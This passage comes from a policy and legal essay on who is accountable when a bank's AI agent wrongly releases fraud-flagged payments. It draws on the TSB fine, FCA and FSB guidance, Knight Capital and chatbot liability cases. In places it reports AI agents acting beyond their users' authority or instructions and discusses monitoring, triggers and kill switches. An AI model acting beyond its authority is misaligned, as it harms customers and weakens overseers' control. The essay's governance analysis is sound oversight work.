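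The original van case falls between these two versions. The bank tested the AI agent, but nothing in the story suggests that the manager had arranged to be told about updates to the model. The outcome would depend on questions like whether she should have done so.

### The TSB case

Regulators have already fined a senior manager over work that someone else carried out. Sabadell, a Spanish banking group, bid for the UK bank TSB in 2015 and, as The Stack recounts, later planned to move TSB's systems to a UK version of Sabadell's platform. TSB outsourced much of the work to a supplier, and the migration in April 2018 went badly. According to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*, the failings affected 5.2 million customers, some of whom waited more than six months for normal service, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress.

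In December 2022 TSB agreed to pay £29.75 million to the FCA and £18.9 million to the PRA, as the Bank of England announced. The PRA later fined a named manager as well. In its *Final Notice* (2023), dated 13 April, it fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for breaching Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 between 7 March 2016 and 22 April 2018. The penalty was £116,600 before a 30% discount for early settlement.

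Abarca was responsible for TSB's relationship with the supplier, and he assured the board that the supplier was ready. The Bank of England found that he had not ensured that TSB kept reassessing the supplier's ability and capacity, or that it obtained sufficient assurance that the supplier was ready to operate the new platform. It also found that he had not thought hard enough about whether to investigate further before giving the board that assurance.

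All three failings have close equivalents in the fraud queue, where a manager who buys an AI agent also has to keep checking a supplier whose product changes, get evidence that the agent is ready, and decide whether that evidence is good enough to pass on to her board. The PRA faulted Abarca for the way he relied on people who could build and run the platform, and it did not need to show that he could have done so himself. The case is the best evidence for the view that a manager stays accountable for work she delegates, even to an outside company with far more technical knowledge.

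The case applies less well in other respects. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning, and the PRA relied on a conduct rule rather than the statutory duty of responsibility. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the findings concerned Abarca's own conduct, and that it remained to be seen whether a senior manager could be liable for subordinates' failings. An AI agent's asking a customer the wrong question is more like a subordinate's failing than a manager's careless assurance to the board, so the TSB case offers little guidance when an agent goes wrong and nobody carelessly vouched for it.

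The two suppliers also differ in what they could tell the bank. TSB's supplier could have checked whether the platform was ready, and TSB could have pressed it for proof. The developer of a language model can share test results but may be unable to predict how an updated model will treat a nervous customer who says she made the payment herself. The manager can ask every question that Abarca failed to ask and still get only an estimate of how likely the model is to respond correctly.

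An AI agent's errors can also be harder to notice than TSB's failure, which locked customers out of their accounts and was obvious within hours. An agent that wrongly releases four payments a day causes no such disruption, and each victim may think she was simply unlucky.

### What the Mills Review heard

The industry has been content with this model of accountability for some time. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), which summarises responses to a discussion paper on AI and machine learning, reported that respondents thought existing governance and the senior managers' rules were sufficient for AI risks. The discussion paper was published in October 2022, before AI agents were a practical concern for banks, so the responses provide little evidence about delegating decisions to agents.

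Mills asked again once AI agents were in use, drawing on 140 written submissions, meetings and roundtables. No firm argued for changing the accountability model, and firms consistently said that senior managers in regulated firms should remain accountable. This is evidence that the people bound by the regime do not find it unworkable, although firms also have reasons to prefer a familiar, flexible regime to a new, detailed one.

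They wanted help applying it. TheCityUK, an industry body, asked in its paper *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* for "targeted clarity" on complex supply chains and unregulated technology providers. Its members disagreed about how much clarity they wanted. Some saw value in non-binding, scenario-based examples, while others wanted the FCA to clarify only where it had evidence of a clearly defined problem.

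Mills agreed that the regime still applies, and assessed how well it works for each of the five human roles described earlier. He found that it works well for operators, collaborators and consultants, though consultants may need to challenge the AI's output effectively. With approvers, accountability remains clear but oversight gets harder. He called the observer role a "pressure point", where a firm will probably struggle to produce evidence of meaningful human control and accountability is "harder to exercise".

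In the fraud queue, therefore, the regime is under most strain below £10,000, where the AI agent releases payments by itself. The Statement of Responsibilities still clearly identifies the senior manager, but it is hard to show what she did to control thousands of releases that no person examined. Mills warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible in practice for the outcomes of AI-mediated decisions.

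He does not assume that the gap will grow. Future models may be less opaque, and better assurance tools, used before and after deployment, could make it easier for senior managers to take reasonable steps, including over a supplier's model. Managers cannot yet rely on either development.

His third recommendation is that the FCA monitor the move towards greater autonomy and adapt its frameworks as needed. The FCA would track how far firms have moved towards the approver and observer roles, and clarify how a senior manager can show that she took reasonable steps when several connected systems contribute to a decision. It would also expect stronger evidence of control, such as testing that continues after launch and alarms for when a system leaves its expected bounds. If supervisors then found that interpreting the existing rules was not enough, the FCA could consider changing them.

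### The Treasury Committee and the FCA's examples

In late 2025 the FCA told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that its approach to AI was technology-neutral and relied on existing frameworks, including the Senior Managers Regime, according to *AI Regulation in Financial Services*, a briefing by the law firm BCLP. In January 2026 the Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a wait-and-see approach, which it said exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It wanted practical guidance from the FCA, including on how much assurance senior managers should have about the AI in their areas.

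The criticism concerned how the regime was applied more than the regime itself. A rule that requires reasonable steps is little help to a manager if nobody tells her what those steps are until after something has gone wrong. She may refuse useful systems, or assume that whatever her competitors do is reasonable.

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published the examples of good and poor practice it had promised in March. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the publication contains 20 short case studies and covers AI that a firm builds, buys, receives inside another product or gives to staff to support their decisions. The examples create no new requirements, and the FCA intends to update them as the technology changes.

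According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA said it is good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in their own business areas and to own its risks from the design stage. They need not be technical experts, but they must understand enough to oversee and challenge its use. The FCA also recommended that firms consider stronger contractual rights to notice of model updates. Before October, the manager in the van case might have said that few banks asked for such notice. She would find that harder to argue now, even though the FCA added no rule.

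The case studies include failures that a regulator could easily describe as missed steps. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise problems or challenge decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI. Some accepted vendors' assurances without testing them, which is similar to what the PRA found at TSB. One firm built a product around a single model and had to redesign the product when that model was retired.

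As an example of better practice, The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) mentions a firm that set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) notes that the FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents, and to establish accountability, escalation routes and compliance controls before deploying more autonomous systems. The FCA also warned that adding a human reviewer can create false comfort while the underlying fault remains. If a bank's analysts keep catching the same mistake, the bank should consider changing the AI agent or how it uses the agent.

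Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, also announced in a speech on the same day that the FCA's existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. She called near-miss reporting for agentic AI "a regulatory priority".

Near-miss reports could help the FCA find problems that no single manager can see. Suppose the developer's update makes AI agents at six banks more likely to accept a customer's confirmation. Each bank notices a few odd releases, recovers the money in time and blames its own instructions. If all six report, the FCA may spot the common cause and warn other banks. That depends on what the FCA counts as significant. A threshold suited to system outages would miss four bad payments a day, while a very low one would produce more reports than the FCA could handle.

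### What if the manager cannot know or control the system?

The strongest objection to this view is that a manager may be accountable for something she can neither understand nor control. Firms told Mills that they expect to remain responsible for outcomes, but many reported limited visibility into the models they buy, or limited control over them. The problem also exists inside firms. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation*, written by lawyers in January 2026, observes that responsibility for AI, knowledge of it and access to its data are usually scattered across technology, operations, compliance and risk teams. The senior manager named in the Statement of Responsibilities may know less about the AI agent than any of these teams.

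According to Legal 500, 81% of firms in the regulators' October survey relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract for their most important bought-in systems. Those can be good controls if the firm tests what the supplier tells it. If it doesn't, its senior manager is relying on untested assurances, much as Abarca was when he addressed the TSB board.

One complaint about the regime is that it is unfair to the manager. The reasonable steps test largely answers this, because she is liable only for failing to take steps that someone in her position could have taken, and nobody could reasonably expect her to predict every output of a language model. The opposite complaint is that the regime is too weak, because no individual is accountable for the harm if the manager did everything reasonable. That is true, but it was also true when human staff made the decisions. A manager who trained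 and supervised her analysts properly was not guilty of misconduct when a skilled fraudster fooled one of them.

But if AI agents make most of the decisions, this may happen more often, and without an analyst who can explain the decision. A larger fine for the firm would not provide that explanation.

The FCA replies that a manager controls the deployment even when she doesn't control the model. She can decide what the AI agent may do, insist on tests, demand notice of changes, watch the results and switch the agent off. The FCA's position that she needs sufficient understanding rather than technical expertise follows from this, as does its view, reported by The Paypers, that agentic systems need continuous and conditional assurance.

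The FCA also thinks it has the means to enforce this. In June, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, accepted in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that AI was evolving faster than traditional regulation, and said that the FCA was rethinking what it meant to be an effective regulator. But he did not ask for new powers over AI when he gave evidence to the Treasury Committee on 13 October. According to Legal 500, he said that the priority was to use existing powers to the full.

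This reply works well for a manager with poor records, who neglected things plainly within her power, but less well for a careful manager, who still can't tell how much testing is enough for an AI agent whose behaviour may change next month. The Committee asked what level of assurance the FCA expects, and illustrative examples without thresholds answer only part of that question. The careful manager will learn the rest from supervisors' questions or, if things go badly, from an enforcement case.

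If the developer will not promise notice of updates, and the bank cannot test often enough to detect them, she can still act without further guidance by cutting the AI agent's limit to a few hundred pounds or giving the releases back to the analysts. Either would cost the bank money and annoy customers whose genuine payments wait longer. If she decides against both, she should write down why.

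## The view that AI agents need their own supervisory guidance

People who want guidance specific to AI agents mostly accept that firms and their managers are accountable. But they complain that general duties don't tell a manager how low to set a limit, how often to repeat tests, or how fast someone must be able to switch the AI agent off.

### Five teams and one sentence

The line about friction in the van case shows why this might matter. At a large bank, a model risk team tests the model, a product team writes the AI agent's instructions, a security team grants access to systems, a procurement team negotiates with the developer, and a conduct team watches complaints. When the product team adds the line about friction, the model stays the same, so the model risk team has nothing to retest, and the access rights and contract don't change either. The conduct team sees fewer complaints about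 needless holds and is pleased. Every team has followed its own policy, but nobody has checked whether the AI agent now lets more fraud through.

*Agent Risk Management*, an essay on a personal blog, describes such failures as operational, technology, vendor, customer and conduct risk "tangled together". With guidance organised around the AI agent, supervisors could address all the teams together and tell the bank to retest after any material change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions, whoever made it.

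Another argument for guidance is about competition between banks. If the careful manager cuts her limit to £500, her customers wait longer for genuine payments than customers of a bank that took the risk. A common minimum standard would protect her from losing business for being careful. Examiners could also compare banks against it before a customer loses money.

### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

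The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setters, but its decisions do not bind them. In November 2024 it thought existing frameworks addressed many of the vulnerabilities that AI might create, though more work might be needed, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*. By 10 June 2026 it had drafted 12 practices for financial firms of all kinds in its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

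CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that 52% of financial respondents to a Cambridge survey said they were already actively using agentic AI, although more than half of those were still running pilots.

The FSB describes agentic AI as autonomous systems "capable of planning, reasoning, and executing complex high-level goals" that each comprise several tasks. It says these agents can change their own objectives as they learn from their surroundings. Many of the UK systems that act within predefined rules might not meet this description. The OCC's broader framework also covers simple rules-based agents.

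The draft's approach to accountability is fairly conventional. The board and senior management decide how much AI risk to accept, and may ban some uses outright, such as fully automated decisions in critical areas. Business units assess the risks of their own systems, a separate risk function assesses them independently, and internal audit provides assurance on the result. The firm records each use of AI, including who is responsible for what. The FSB also wants the staff who monitor a system after launch to be different from those who designed it. At the invented bank, this would mean that someone outside the product team also judged the team's sentence about friction.

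Some banks already keep extra records for AI agents, including which tools each agent can use and what guardrails apply to it. The FSB found that a few of the more mature banks "certify" an AI agent for use within defined boundaries. If the mortgage department wants to reuse the AI agent that handles fraud holds, it can look up what the bank has approved that agent to do.

The FSB is more radical about human oversight. It accepts that real-time human monitoring of AI agents' decisions becomes impractical as their use grows. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake in any of them. Other AI systems may have to do some of the monitoring. Even then, the FSB says, "financial institutions and individuals retain ultimate accountability".

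This means a person can be accountable for a decision without having seen it. The FSB calls the remaining role "human-in-command". The person in this role decides how much autonomy the system gets, sets the guardrails and manages its overall impact. They can explain why the limit is £10,000 but probably can't explain why the AI agent released the van payment.

The FSB suggests three controls for AI agents that carry out financial transactions. One or two people should approve transactions above a certain value, the firm should keep an audit trail, and it should restrict the agent's direct access to payment systems so that a person has to carry out the payment. The invented bank has the first control and, if its logs are good enough, the second. It has rejected the third for smaller payments because its agent is meant to make those itself. The FSB calls its practices a menu, so the bank hasn't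 broken any rule by rejecting one. The FSB gives no figure for "a certain value", so the manager still can't tell whether £10,000 is too high.

Even the terminology is not settled. The FSB uses "human-on-the-loop" more loosely than the OCC does, to mean a person who intervenes periodically or only where necessary. Analysts who check a sample of the previous day's releases might just fit that description.

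### What changed between June and October

The FSB (2026) published more than 120 responses to the draft, from global banks, insurers, exchanges, consumer groups, AI vendors and private individuals. JPMorgan Chase said it was "strongly aligned" with the approach. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body for large banks and securities firms, also broadly agreed, but it wanted the text to stay principles-based and technology-neutral and did not want supervisors to turn it into prescriptive rules.

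Foveal Risk Advisory, a small consultancy, accepted that people can't continuously monitor AI agents, but objected that the FSB had framed oversight "entirely as an internal control matter". A bank could follow every practice the FSB lists and still have no answer for a customer whose payment rights an AI agent's action affects. The criticism is fair, because the practices are meant to prevent a wrong release and don't settle whether the van buyer can recover her £8,000 after one.

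The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB strengthened the recommendations on AI agents, citing feedback on the draft, growing interest among firms, and the distinct risks and controls involved. It now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek a person's approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) explains that the intensity of oversight should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

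A trigger based on something other than the amount can be more useful than a monetary limit. The invented bank's only trigger is its £10,000 threshold, which the van payment did not reach. The bank could also review a payment when the receiving account is less than a week old, the customer has never met the payee, or the supplier hasn't refreshed the risk score since the account opened. Any of these triggers would have sent the van payment to an analyst, but they would also have sent her many harmless payments. The FSB leaves the bank to decide how many of those to accept.

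The FSB also withdrew its June recommendation that firms adapt human-resources controls to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". In October it instead told firms to recognise that AI agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A manager who thinks of an AI agent as a junior analyst may assume that it will notice when an instruction makes no sense. The earlier idea did have some appeal, since a bank already knows how to give a new employee limited authority and a supervisor. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning from the final report, that the actions and capabilities of AI agents can change "if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts", such as the sentence about friction.

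### Singapore and FINRA

Singapore addresses the problem in one text for finance and another for everyone. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), its central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The proposals cover AI agents as well as generative AI and older models. MAS planned to give firms a year to adjust after issuing the final guidelines. In June the FSB was still citing the consultation version.

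Under the proposals, the board and senior management oversee AI risk. The firm identifies where it uses AI, keeps an inventory, and rates each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The rating determines how strict the controls should be, including testing, human oversight, monitoring and controls on changes to the system. An AI agent that releases payments would score highly on impact and reliance, because no person checks the payment before it goes out.

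In 2023, MAS also convened Project MindForge, a group of banks, industry associations and technology companies. According to the FSB, the group produced a toolkit in March 2026 to help firms put AI risk management into practice. This division of labour seems sensible because the regulator sets expectations that should last, and practitioners write the detail, which they can revise without a new consultation.

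The second text is the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026 by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees Singapore's technology and media sectors. The framework is voluntary and applies to any industry. The IMDA asks organisations to decide first whether a task suits an AI agent, and then to limit the tools and data that the agent can reach. People should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. The IMDA also asks organisations to allocate responsibility among their own decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users, and to set out in contracts what outside suppliers must do. This guidance on responsibility comes closer to addressing the problem of the five teams than the other texts do.

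In its annual oversight report for 2026, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms in the United States, warned that an AI agent might act without human approval or beyond the authority its user intended, and that a chain of steps could be hard to trace afterwards. It suggested that firms consider where to involve a person in the process and how to track and restrict an AI agent's actions. FINRA added no new requirements, so a broker's existing duty to supervise its business still applies to what its AI agents do.

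| Text | Who is accountable | Limits expected | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB practices | The firm and named individuals, under the board's oversight | Prohibited actions, triggers for approval, controls on payments | No |
| MAS proposals | The board and senior management | Controls that tighten with impact, complexity and reliance | No, but MAS may weigh compliance when it assesses a firm |
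| IMDA framework | The organisation, with duties allocated inside it and to suppliers | Restricted tools and data; approval of irreversible actions | No |
| FINRA report | The brokerage firm, under existing supervision rules | Suggested guardrails and human checkpoints | No new duties |

None of the four gives a number, such as a maximum payment or a minimum frequency of tests. Financial regulators have written much more exact rules for trading algorithms, which also act without a person approving each action.

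### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a large US broker that handled share orders for other firms' retail customers. In the last week of July 2012 its engineers installed new code on the servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked his work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a different function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The setting therefore activated the new code on seven servers and the old function on the eighth.

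That function was supposed to stop when the market had filled the customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted filled shares, so the function no longer stopped. When trading opened on 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server, which sent out a stream of orders for each. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million, and only an emergency rescue by investors kept it in business.

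Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made it worse because those servers began running the old function as well.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had adopted a rule for this in 2010, and it had been in force for about a year. The market-access rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds and reject orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. In general, the broker itself must control these checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built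 up, but it had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders.

A specific rule failed to prevent the loss, but it made the failure easy to describe. In October 2013, less than 15 months after the loss, the SEC announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, the agency's first case under the rule. UK regulators took more than four and a half years to fine TSB for its failed migration. The cases differ in too many ways to credit the rule with the whole difference in speed, but it must help investigators to be able to check whether a threshold existed and whether it blocked anything.

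The European Union went further with rules that took effect in January 2018. A person designated by senior management must authorise a trading algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. The firm must test the algorithm away from live markets, then introduce it with limits such as caps on the number and value of its orders. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm also needs a "kill" function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

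### What carries over to AI agents

The most useful lesson from Knight is that a limit must be able to block transactions. If the invented bank's £10,000 limit is written only in the AI agent's instructions, it cannot block a payment, just as the $2 million limit on Knight's account could not block trades. The payment system should refuse to release more than £10,000, whatever the AI agent requests.

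The bank should also limit the total value the AI agent can release each day. With 2,000 holds a day and a ceiling of £10,000 each, the agent could in principle release £20 million before the analysts arrive the next morning. If it normally releases £1.5 million a day, a hard stop at £2 million would limit the damage from an update that made it approve everything. The bank could also adopt the European rule on authorising updates and extend it to changes in the agent's instructions.

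Those controls work against runaway failures like Knight's, but they would do almost nothing about the AI agent's ordinary mistakes. Four wrong releases of £8,000 each come to £32,000, which would be too small to stand out in a daily total of £1.5 million.

Trading rules can be exact partly because an order consists of a price, a quantity and a security, and software can compare each of these with a threshold before the order is sent. The message that the AI agent sent to the van buyer has no comparable values. A filter could block abusive language or a request for her password, but no threshold could have shown that asking whether she made the payment was less useful than asking whether she had seen the van.

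Testing is harder for the same reason. A firm can replay last year's market data through a trading algorithm, and the results are informative even though the firm's own orders would have moved prices a little. The bank can replay old payments too, but if the AI agent asks a different question from the one the customer was originally asked, the recorded answer doesn't fit and the bank would have to invent the rest of the conversation.

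Stopping an AI agent also leaves more to sort out than cancelling a trading firm's unexecuted orders. The trading firm may still hold unwanted shares, but it can count them. If the bank switches off its AI agent at noon, some customers are halfway through an exchange, some payments can't be recovered, and new holds keep arriving. If an analyst needs ten minutes per case, a full day's 2,000 holds would take 333 hours, or nearly 48 analysts working seven hours each. A bank that has moved most of its analysts to other jobs could hardly use its kill switch, because too few people would be left to review the holds.

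The FSB allows for this, describing a kill switch that ranges from complete shutdown, which it associates with algorithmic trading, to a gradual handover from autonomous to human operation. For the fraud queue, a gradual handover could mean first cutting the limit to £500 and sending only larger payments to analysts. The bank would need to rehearse the handover, since Knight's engineers made the firm's losses worse while trying to stop them.

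### The case against special guidance

Specific guidance quickly becomes outdated, which is roughly the reason the US agencies gave for leaving AI agents out of their April guidance. The FSB's reference to synthetic employees lasted four months, even though the draft it appeared in had only 12 broad practices and no numbers. A rule written in 2024 might have required banks to have a person approve every action an AI agent took, which the FSB now thinks is impractical at scale.

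This is a stronger argument against binding rules than against guidance. The FSB could drop its mistaken idea in October because banks had no legal duty to follow it. If it had been in a regulation, banks might have spent those months writing appraisal forms for software. But trading rules have lasted well where they specify a function, such as the ability to cancel orders at once, and let the firm choose the technology. A rule requiring banks to be able to suspend an AI agent and still serve their customers would probably last through several generations of models.

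Special guidance can also duplicate what firms already have to do. Much of the FSB's text would apply to any important computer system, including the parts on assigning responsibilities, keeping records, testing before launch and monitoring suppliers. A bank that already does these things has another document to compare with its policies, and an international bank may have several. But the FSB's triggers for approval and its controls on payments address questions that general duties leave open. A shorter text containing only those triggers and controls would be easier to defend.

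The trade body's worry about prescriptive rules has some basis too. The FSB does not intend its practices to be an international standard, but in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expects them to influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their own governance with them. Once examiners in several countries use the practices as a checklist, a bank will find it hard to explain why it skipped an item. Some banks may then collect evidence for each item instead of asking whether the AI agent works. But vague duties have a similar effect, because a manager who doesn't know what will count as reasonable also collects whatever evidence she can.

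Detailed requirements could burden small firms the most. A large bank can give model testing, security and supplier contracts to separate teams, while one person at a credit union may handle all three. The FSB says smaller firms may modify the practices or apply only those relevant to them, and it has seen banks with limited use of AI keep their inventories on spreadsheets. Its respondents included bodies that represent community banks and credit unions.

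Suppose a bank with 60 employees buys the same AI agent for its fraud holds. It can't run thousands of test conversations every time the developer updates the model, and a rule that required this would in practice forbid the purchase. But it can cap what the AI agent may release in a day, have a member of staff handle payments to newly opened accounts, and make sure two people know how to switch the AI agent off. With perhaps 20 holds a day, those two people could also clear the queue by the end of the afternoon.

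## How the law attributes an AI agent's acts: as a tool, a legal agent or a legal person

Supervisors can question the bank about the van payment, but the woman who lost £8,000 wants her money back. She may get it back under UK payment rules without suing. If she doesn't, she has to persuade a court that the AI agent's release of the payment counts as the bank's act and that the act was a legal wrong against her.

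People often confuse attributing an act to someone with finding that person at fault. Suppose a bank's website offers savers 4% when the bank meant 3%. A saver who accepts in good faith normally has a contract at 4%. Attribution here is strict, meaning that the offer counts as the bank's however careful its web team was. If a light fitting falls on the same saver in a branch, the fitting is clearly the bank's, but in England she must generally prove negligence, which means showing that someone failed to take reasonable care of it. Most people who suffer accidental harm outside a contract also have to prove negligence.

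The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, published *AI and the Law* in 2025 as a discussion paper that proposes no reforms. The paper starts from the fact that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one, and a claimant has to find a person or company to sue instead. The Commission worries about "liability gaps", in which an AI system does harm and no one is liable. It adds that a gap isn't always a defect, since people already suffer plenty of harm for which no one is liable.

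Lawyers have suggested treating an AI agent as a tool, a legal agent or a legal person. Courts and legislatures have so far mostly treated it as a tool.

### The AI agent as a tool

If the law treats the AI agent as a tool, its acts are the bank's acts. The bank switched it on, profits from it and can switch it off. A customer who gets a message from her bank can't tell whether a person, a script or a language model wrote it, and on this view she doesn't need to know.

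US contract law has worked roughly this way since 1999. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. The official comments treat such a program as a tool of whoever uses it. The drafters also foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

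Under the Act, an individual who makes a mistake when ordering through a firm's program, such as typing 100 instead of 10, can undo the order if the program gave her no chance to correct the mistake. She must act promptly and must not have used what she received. The firm has no matching right when its own program makes an error, and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

The best-known decision about a chatbot's error comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

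According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

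The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Rivers had to find that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy. He did not hold that a firm is automatically liable for whatever its chatbot tells people. Air Canada gave him no evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot, and he relied largely on the contradiction between two parts of its website. He saw no reason why a customer should check one against the other. Good test records might have made it much harder to find a lack of reasonable care. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

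California has since barred arguments like Air Canada's by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. A claimant who sues for negligence must still prove it.

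### What the van buyer would have to prove

The tool view makes attribution easy for the van buyer. The bank released her payment, and it can't blame the AI agent.

The rest of her claim is harder to establish. The AI agent only asked whether she had made the payment herself. If it had told her that the seller's account was safe, she could have argued, like Moffatt, that she had relied on a careless and false statement. She might also fail to establish that the bank owed her a duty to ask a better question, because the UK Supreme Court held in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023) that a bank's basic duty is to carry out the payments its customer authorises.

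Suppose that she does. The Law Commission illustrates the remaining steps with a hypothetical household robot that injures a baby while cleaning. The makers had tested it thoroughly, it had never hurt anyone before, and nobody can discover why it did. The makers could argue that the injury was unforeseeable, but the Commission doubts that this would succeed. The law asks only whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, and a machine moving around a baby might obviously hurt it somehow. The makers' better defence is that they took every reasonable precaution and so were not careless. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further on foreseeability, arguing that reports of AI agents exceeding their instructions now put everyone on notice, so a deployer can't rely on the unpredictability of its own AI agent.

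A bank that screens for fraud can hardly call a fraudulent payment unforeseeable. A court would judge whether the people who chose the limit, wrote the instructions and decided how often to retest had taken enough care. The bank's error rate of one release in 500 might even help it. If its analysts used to release one bad payment in 300, the bank could say that it had made customers safer. The van buyer would then have to point to something more specific, such as the failure to retest after the developer's update, and she would need the bank's records to do that.

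English lawyers have broadly accepted this approach. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos and supported by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. The statement isn't binding, but courts may find it persuasive. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that English law can largely deal with such harms without a special regime for AI. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that negligence often determines who pays when no contract allocates the risk.

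### Whose knowledge counts?

Some legal rules depend on what a party knew, but a tool has no knowledge. The leading case on this is *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal about two trading programs.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by algorithm. In April 2017 a lapse by Quoine's staff cut Quoine's trading software off from outside prices, so the software stopped placing orders. With few orders left on the exchange, B2C2's program used a fallback price that its programmer had set, 10 bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the going rate. The exchange was automatically selling off the positions of traders whose collateral had apparently run short, and it filled B2C2's orders at that price. B2C2 received roughly 3,000 bitcoin for about 300 ether. Quoine's staff noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

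Quoine argued that the trades were void because the traders on the other side had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew and intended from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the emergency price to protect B2C2, not to exploit anyone's mistake, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

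The majority's approach suits a program that always does the same thing with the same inputs, as B2C2's did. Suppose the van buyer had answered the AI agent's question by writing that she hadn't seen the van yet but the seller sounded honest. The log would then contain a clear warning that no one at the bank had read. A court following *Quoine* would look for the programmer, and might find the developer's engineers, the bank's engineers or the product team's writer, none of whom had heard of this customer. Lord Mance's test would at least take account of the message.

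The same difficulty arises in criminal law. Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, it is an offence to make a false statement, knowingly or recklessly, in order to induce someone to make an investment agreement. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system has learned that false claims sell better and writes to investors without anyone checking. The company didn't know about any particular false claim, and it would be reckless only if it was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it. That may be hard to prove if its testing had suggested the risk was small. Perhaps nobody would have committed the offence, even though investors had read false claims sent in the company's name.

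### The AI agent as a legal agent

Agency law is attractive for AI agents mainly because it has dealt for centuries with delegates who misunderstand or exceed their instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) takes its definition of agency from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law. Under that definition, agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents.

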